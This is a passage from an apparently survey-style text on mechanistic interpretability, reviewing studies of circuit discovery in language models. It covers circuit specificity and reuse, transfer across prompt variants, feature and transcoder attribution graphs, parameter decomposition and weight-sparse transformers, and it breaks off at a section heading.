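### Components that every task needs

Removing the circuit that EAP-IG found for a task harmed that task barely more than removing the circuit it found for an unrelated one. This is to be expected, because the circuits for different tasks share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of the heads was a sink, with 76 per cent of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Another gave an average of 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt. On addition problems, it gave 34 per cent to the digits, and on the name task, it gave 47 per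 cent to the names.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components they share and those that belong to only one of the two, using stricter circuits whose components appeared in every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task but addition. Removing the components that only one task used generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, because when the components found only in its circuit were removed, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks. At least one task in the study therefore has a component circuit that is partly specific to it.

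The size of the circuits may exaggerate the lack of specificity elsewhere. Ten per cent of Gemma 2 2B's components is 24, and nearly all of the 24 that EAP-IG chose were MLPs. The model has only 26 MLPs, so any two sets of 24 must share at least 22. Removing almost all of a model's MLPs will also make it fail at nearly everything, whichever task the researcher used to select them. The gap was just as small in the Llama models, where heads make up more of the circuits, but these circuits still contain more than half of the MLPs. Neuron circuits also became less specific as they grew. When Li and Subramani tripled the size of each example's circuit, the gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

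The random control has a related weakness. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLPs, so none are left for a control set with the same mix of heads and MLPs. Removing heads instead probably does less damage, which makes the component circuit's measured necessity too high.

The attribution method also matters. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (the units in both circuits divided by the units in either) of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The two methods' component scores on a single example were also only weakly correlated, at 0.36 on average. Whether a component appears in a circuit may therefore depend as much on the method as on the task. This applies most to the large EAP-IG circuits. RelP selects fewer MLPs in the Gemma models, and its component circuits there had specificity gaps of about 13 points.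 In the Llama and Qwen models, RelP's gaps were also close to zero.

### Neurons that differ between examples

At the level of neurons, a behaviour comes from many small contributions rather than a few large ones, much as partial rules combine to solve an arithmetic problem. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, but on average only about 2,200 recur in at least half of a task's examples. In all the models, effectively no neurons recur in at least 85 per cent of the examples.

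Recurring neurons are often important, as the necessity scores show, but removing them left accuracy on the name task unchanged. Li and Subramani examined this more closely in Gemma 2 2B with features extracted by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal state into more interpretable parts. Removing the 256 features that recurred across the name prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing the top 10 per cent of features for each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. These individual sets were also several times larger, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it supports Li and Subramani's conclusion that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A researcher who kept only the recurring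 units would have found a circuit for the template and missed the part that selects the name.

Consistency may also depend on how long a model has trained. In OLMo-2-1B, component reuse was highest during the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined. Li and Subramani tested only short tasks with a single answer, and larger models might behave differently.

### Keeping a circuit and removing it

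Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, used a different kind of test and found much more specific circuits. They trained a small network to propose sets of heads and MLPs. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the outputs of all components outside it with outputs from another prompt for the same task. The circuit passes if its KL divergence from the full model is at most 20 per cent of the divergence with every component replaced. Training rewards passing circuits that do not contain a smaller passing one, which pushes the network to leave out unnecessary components.

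Tsui and colleagues applied this to 24 simple tasks in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,188 heads and MLPs. The tasks belonged to four families: factual knowledge, arithmetic, grammar, and sequences such as days and months. For each task, they combined the minimal circuits they found into one set of components. Three sets shown in detail had 36, 63 and 81 components. When a set was run alone, accuracy averaged 0.86 on its own task and 0.08 on tasks from other families.

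The score of 0.08 is well below chance. The test measures how often the model ranks the right answer above the answer for the other prompt, so random guessing would score 0.5. The components outside the circuit carry information about that other prompt. When the circuit does not suit the task, they usually determine the output, so the model ranks the other prompt's answer higher.

The search found no circuits for grammar and circuits for only some of the knowledge and sequence tasks. The circuits it found for arithmetic tasks also worked on most of the other arithmetic tasks. For most tasks, Tsui and colleagues found and tested the circuits on the same ten prompts. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, they tested circuits on new multiple-choice exam questions. The circuits scored 21 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the full model scored 64 per cent. The Qwen3-8B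 circuits may therefore be less specific to their tasks on new prompts.

Even so, the results need not contradict those of Li and Subramani, because keeping a circuit and removing it test different things. Suppose tasks A and B both need a general part G, and each also needs its own part, S_A or S_B. The circuit for A is then G plus S_A.

| What the researcher does | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
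| Remove the circuit for A (G and S_A) | Fails | Fails |
| Keep only the circuit for A | Works | Fails |
| Remove only S_A | Fails | Works |

Both results are correct, even though the circuit looks unspecific when it is removed, because B loses G, and specific when only the circuit is kept, because B loses S_B.

Spare components can also make the two tests give different results. If either of two circuits can perform a task, keeping just one is enough, but removing just one has no effect. Tsui and colleagues found evidence of such alternatives in Qwen3-1.7B. For one exam subject, they recovered 14 circuits that used 189 components in total but had only 7 in common.

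Dividing the components into a general part and a task-specific part works well for addition, but not for the other tasks in Li and Subramani's study. For those tasks, removing only the components exclusive to a task did not specifically harm that task. Those components might have backups, or the attribution method might have selected some of them by mistake. The two studies also used different models, search methods and replacement values, and neither ran both tests on the same circuits. Removing the Qwen3-8B circuits from the full model would directly show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

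### Shared machinery as a finding

Li and Subramani point out that non-specific circuits are a failure only if one assumes each task should have its own circuit. Models may instead learn general operations, such as retrieving a relevant word from the prompt, and use them for many tasks. Such reuse could help them handle tasks they have not seen, and the shared components would then be worth studying in themselves. The Llama head that attends to digits in one task and names in another fits this view, as does the reuse of heads that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium.

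This interpretation is harder to defend for MLPs. Because of superposition, two tasks can use different features in the same MLP, and they would appear to share machinery if their circuits were made of whole MLPs. In GPT-J, sums and factual questions depended on largely different output dimensions of the same MLP. In Li and Subramani's models, neuron circuits for different tasks had almost no overlap, except for the two sets of science questions. Much of the apparent sharing may therefore come from tasks using different parts of the same MLP.

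However, some of the sharing seems to extend to neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neuron circuit reduced accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions by 26 to 31 per cent, though the colour and science tasks also share a multiple-choice format. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 shared MLPs in Llama-3.2-3B do, so it is unclear whether the tasks use the same operations in these MLPs or just different neurons within them.

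## Whether a task has a single circuit

Search algorithms return one circuit for each set of prompts, so researchers speak of "the circuit" for a task. In doing so, they assume that the model handles all the prompts in the same way and that another search would find the same edges. Researchers who apply a result to other models also assume that those models work the same way as the one studied.

### One circuit from two mechanisms

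Rai and colleagues tested what a search returns when the prompts need different mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts. An entity-binding prompt lists several objects and the box each is in, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and measured faithfulness on new prompts.

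| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition, 55 per cent only in the one for entity binding, and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore a combination of two circuits, not a third mechanism that solves both tasks. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges, so a circuit with 5 per cent of them is easily large enough to contain two mechanisms. A researcher who mistook the two tasks for one would see a good faithfulness score and might try to describe the mixed circuit as a single procedure.

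The same thing could happen within a single task. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the wording, some added a person or a number, and some replaced names with single letters. They searched for a circuit on each variant separately, then tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to a variant if it was less faithful there than the circuit found on that variant, by more than sampling noise. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

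| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, though 101 of the pairs come from entity binding. One-way transfer does not necessarily mean that there are two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from a group of three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the two-number circuit did not work on the three-number sums. The longer sums may require everything the shorter ones do and more. Some of the failures were large, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The seven pairs in which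 neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before the search, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version has four steps:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score, and record which edges these are.
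3. Compress each record to 20 numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records.
4. Run the usual search on each group.

On a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Each group's circuit was faithful on its own task but had close to zero faithfulness on almost all prompts from the other. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every group's circuit worked on both tasks.

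Grouping was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, it mostly kept the two variants apart, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, it did not consistently do better than random splits. Rai and colleagues also had to specify the number of groups for these tests because the automatic criterion created too many, and someone studying a new task would not know that number. They therefore treat the groups as untested hypotheses about where mechanisms differ.

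### A circuit for every prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each name prompt instead of averaging over prompts. To find out why a head attends to a particular token, their method, ACC++, splits the head's QK matrix into directions and measures how much each earlier component contributes to the attention along each one. It then removes the largest contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. ACC++ then repeats these steps for the heads that sent those signals, working back towards the input. The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

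In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they fell into smaller families based on the wording of the templates. The two GPT-2 families shared many signals, but the signals received by the name mover 9.9 differed greatly between them. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attends to it. When the right name comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

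Different signals could come from a single mechanism. A mechanism that directs head 9.9's attention to either the first or the second name would send it opposite signals for the two orders. Earlier work had found that the S-inhibition heads encode the order in this way. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on the other family's prompts. The descriptions of the signals are also tentative, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small received one that fitted better than chance.

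A similar pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model, on name prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same components in each language but partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but this last result is only suggestive because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

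### Different circuits from repeated searches

Bayat Makou and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the required computation the same and changing details of the prompts that should not matter. In their main task, copying, the prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth. The rule is the same for any words, so they drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and from a mixture of all four as a control. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

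Even searches within one band returned different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. But a circuit found on one set of prompts did about as well on another set from the same band, with average accuracy between 99 and 102 per cent of the original in each model.

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, but the edges that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much with the others. To test whether the model handles rare and common words differently, the researchers took the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits and added them to the edges common to all five. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

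In another test, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

Redundancy is a likely explanation, since ACDC tends to keep only one of two interchangeable routes, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. The experiments do not show whether the model normally uses several routes at once. To find out, researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits, separately and together.

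In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 per cent accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were only 72 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. Rai and colleagues would probably have counted it as one-way transfer, which is another reason not to treat one-way transfer as proof of two mechanisms. A second task, subject-verb agreement, also produced different circuits that transferred well, but in four of the five models the asymmetry was reversed.

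### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The testing method can hide differences between circuits. Suppose a search selects the edge from head A to head B, but not the edges from A to heads C and D. An edge-level test passes A's clean output only to B, while C and D receive A's output from the corrupted prompt. A source-level test passes A's clean output to all three, so it tests a larger circuit than the search found.

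Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges that all five conditions shared. Source-level testing raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12 to about 97 per cent. The shared edges seem to explain nearly everything under the source-level test, although they can barely do the task on their own. The inflation is much smaller for complete circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the complete circuits had an edge-level accuracy of 88 per cent, so source-level testing could add at most 12 points.

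### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can't list every possible circuit in a language model, but they can in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

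They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each remaining neuron. On average, 536 different assignments fitted each circuit, which gave more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out their steps. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network that passed every causal test, including some for each algorithm.

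The numbers depend on how lenient the criteria are. A circuit qualified if it gave the right outputs, whether or not it was minimal or complete, so adding a harmless connection to one circuit could produce another that qualified. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which might also happen in language models. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000.

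Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But if the aim is to find out which computation the network performs, these criteria are too weak, and researchers would have to justify what they leave out as well as what they include.

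### Several mechanisms or several circuits

Rai and colleagues found evidence of several mechanisms within one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found several circuits for one mechanism. In both cases, the circuits share only some of their edges. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test whether each circuit works on the other's prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall the answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The researchers then ran their usual searches on those six.

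The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the edges of circuits from both studies.

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap | Result on each other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying words from different frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Work (86% accuracy, 88% on their own) |
| Copying and recalling from a table, small transformers | 0.21 | Fail (58% accuracy, nearly 100% on their own) |
| Task variants where neither circuit transfers | 0.45 (median) | Fail |
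| Task variants where both circuits transfer | 0.54 (median) | Work |

The copying circuits in the first row work on each other's prompts, while the circuits in the third row do not, even though they overlap more. The studies used different search methods and circuit sizes, so the overlap figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that overlap alone is a poor guide to whether circuits work on each other's prompts.

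Transfer tests can miss separate mechanisms. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding would pass on both tasks because it contains both mechanisms, so researchers must search for a circuit on each set of prompts separately. Tests on edges between whole components can also miss differences within a component, such as when a head receives different signals on different prompts.

### Training and model size

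A model's heads can also change roles during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using snapshots taken over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which turns an item such as "Thursday" into the next in its sequence, lost that role to another head. Performance on the tasks remained stable.

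Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm for the name task changed during training by using path patching to measure three of its steps at many points. For example, they compared the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers with the effect of ablating the input from all earlier heads. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores changed little once the circuit had formed and were generally above 50 per cent. The algorithm therefore seems more stable than the set of heads that carries it out. There were some differences between models. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

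The method may favour this conclusion. The researchers looked for the head types already known from GPT-2 small, and counted a head only if it behaved like one of them and ablating it made the model worse. With a score just above 50 per cent, other mechanisms could also be involved. All the models came from one family, with the same architecture and training data.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

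Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 heads and MLPs in all. The model had to answer multiple-choice exam questions with a letter from A to D. Chinchilla could do this, but a seven-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing.

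The researchers used direct logit attribution to find 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, that supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct effect on the right letter. When they patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, they recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. These components are only the end of the circuit, and the experiment does not show how the model determines which answer is right.

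The most informative were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Other heads first bring information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt, much like the content gatherers in GPT-2 medium. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without reducing the heads' effect. They suspected that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

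Researchers changed the answer labels to test whether the heads in Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit use only an item's place in the list. If they do, they should work just as well when the options are O, E, B and P. But with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. Place in the list is thus only part of the explanation, and the circuit is partly specific to the labels A to D.

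### Different heads in models of similar size

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have ordinary MLPs. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP into 64 parts and uses eight of them for each token. Xu selected heads whose attention patterns matched the types known from GPT-2 small and replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows how this changed accuracy on the name task, in percentage points.

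| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head is different in each model. As a check, Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Ablating random heads instead of name movers lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.5 points in OLMoE but 9.6 in OLMo, so much of OLMo's 17-point drop from ablating name movers may not be specific to those heads. The models also differed on other tasks. Ablating five heads chosen for the year-comparison task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, but by only 1 point in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE.

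Some of the contrast on the name task comes from the choice of measure and from ablating one type of head at a time. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone did not hurt performance, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model favour the wrong name. The combined result is closer to that of Tigges and colleagues, who found both types important in Pythia models of various sizes.

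In Xu's tests, GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57 per cent of prompts, while Wang and colleagues found that it did so on more than 99 per cent of very similar ones. Until someone explains this discrepancy, Xu's comparison is weak evidence that models of this size solve the name task in fundamentally different ways.

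## Smaller units and sparser models

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs can hide differences inside a component. Some researchers therefore describe the model in smaller units, while others train models to have small circuits.

### Circuits made of features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector from inside a model as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70M. Each one splits a vector x into

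x = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part that the features fail to reproduce. Training penalises both large errors and high feature activity. There are 64 times as many features as x has dimensions, but only a few are active at once. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in x.

Marks and colleagues treated every feature and every error term as a node. They estimated each node's effect with averaged gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges, and kept the nodes and edges above a threshold. They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". With the earliest layers left intact, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover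 half. The comparison favors the features, because each error term is a whole vector but counts as one node. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely damaged the model.

The researchers labelled one circuit of 86 nodes by hand. In one of its two paths, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and make matching verbs more likely. In the other, features that detect the start of the inserted clause help carry this information to the clause's end. The account is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, because the researchers had to leave out most of what the model does on the task to get a circuit small enough to label.

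### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an MLP's output but not how the MLP computes it. A transcoder is trained to imitate the MLP itself, predicting its output from its input through a wide layer of features, few of which are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

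To explain one prediction, they draw an attribution graph:

1. Run the prompt and replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Add an error term wherever the features fall short, so that every value matches the original run.
2. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at their values on this prompt. The effect of one feature on the input of another is now linear.
3. For each pair of active features, multiply the first one's activation by the weight between them. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge has a strength of 1.5.
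4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit, much like the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 should have given 92.

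These graphs leave much unexplained. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally". It omits the step that defines an induction head, which is matching the second "Aunt" to the first. On multiple-choice questions, a graph also doesn't show how the model found the right option. Error terms are a second gap because they have no inputs, so nothing can be traced back through them. On a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and the researchers could not determine what triggered the refusal.

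A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. When transcoders replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, without error terms, the top prediction stayed the same on only 50 per cent of test prompts, although the test set excluded the easiest prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match by construction, so a meaningful test has to compare the effects of an intervention. One layer after the intervention, the effects in the graph's version of the model and in the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

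Letting features write to many layers makes this problem worse. In one graph built with ordinary transcoders, a path runs through seven features for Copenhagen in successive layers. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in the first layer, which is easier to read but hides any steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the same failure in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps.

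### Neurons without a trained dictionary

Arora and colleagues questioned whether features are needed. In earlier comparisons, the "neurons" were often the numbers in an MLP's output vector. Nothing in particular pushes those numbers to have separate meanings, because the model only adds the whole vector to the stream. The intermediate units are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when built from intermediate units than when built from outputs. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed the model's performance on the task.

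These neuron circuits have no error terms, and researchers don't have to train anything to find them. But the test leaves the attention heads intact. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons, and it took roughly 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. Li and Subramani found that the neurons that matter can also differ greatly between examples.

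The researchers also traced a two-step inference in the instruction-tuned version of the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. Tracing returned 257 neurons, each of which could be examined through a description written by a language model. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had found the same six groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders.

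Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name another state's capital. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that the model goes through the two steps internally. The experiments provide less evidence about the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

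### Splitting the weights

Features and neurons describe what passes through a model on a given prompt. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project of the company Goodfire, split up the weights instead. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the stream in one direction, v_c, and writes in one direction, u_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The method split its 24 matrices, not counting the embedding and unembedding, into about 10,000 pieces in use. An average of 205 of these mattered at any one token position.

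The method applies to attention as well as MLPs, and its pieces can span several heads. In the second layer, one pair of pieces makes each token attend to the previous one, acting through several of the layer's six heads. A search for a single previous-token head would have found only part of this mechanism.

The method differs from others in its strict definition of an unimportant piece. Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same when unimportant pieces are removed in any combination, in whole or in part. If two pieces cancel each other out, a learned mask might drop both because removing them together changes nothing, even though removing either one alone would change the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most.

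For example, given the prompt "The princess lost", the full model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched twice for the pieces behind this prediction, once without the adversary and once with it.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her", all other pieces off | Probability of "her", adversary controls the other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (found without the adversary) | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
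| 150 (found with the adversary) | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" by promoting pronouns. The six work so well alone only because everything that favours other words is switched off. The set of 150 is closer to what the model does, but the researchers did not try to explain all of it. They suspect that the same problem affects most research that finds circuits with learned masks.

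When only the pieces that the decomposition marked as important were active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. A stronger adversary could still break the model by removing pieces marked as unimportant. Braun and colleagues do not know how much robustness to demand, because a strong enough adversary can also exploit random interference between pieces that the model never uses together.

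### Training a model with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI changed the model rather than the units. If each neuron has only a few connections, it is harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

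They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes are neurons, individual channels inside attention heads, and the places where these read from or write to one number in the residual stream. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. To prune the model, they gave each node i a trainable number τᵢ and replaced its activation xᵢ with

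xᵢ if τᵢ > 0, and its average over the training data otherwise

Training adjusted these numbers to make the circuit as small as possible while still reaching a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training used the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

At any given task loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Part of this gap comes from the counting method. Pruning removes nodes, not individual weights, so nearly every possible connection between a dense model's remaining nodes counts as an edge. Ablating a sparse model's circuit while leaving the rest intact severely harmed task performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

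The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP is active for either kind of mark. A second neuron gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark wherever it is.
3. The head copies the second signal to the final token. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative one that of a single mark.

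This is a complete account of the pruned circuit, down to individual weights. No comparable account exists for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over all the tokens so far and averages a signal that is present only at opening brackets. A later head promotes two closing brackets if this average is high enough.

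An average depends on the length of the text, so this method should fail in predictable ways. Suppose that each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the cut-off is 0.15. These numbers are invented, but the model uses this mechanism.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
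| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The researchers confirmed both kinds of error. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. These results are stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the circuit predicted errors on prompts the researchers hadn't used to find it. They also suggest that the dense models count brackets in a similar way, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

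The simplified description of the bracket counter omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the researchers merged some redundant nodes by hand. They interpreted only three circuits this way, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

It is still unclear how well such circuits describe what the sparse model does. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the model's true computations. The six-piece explanation of "her" shows how this can happen, because these masks were also trained without an adversary. The OpenAI researchers write that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

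### The cost of sparse weights

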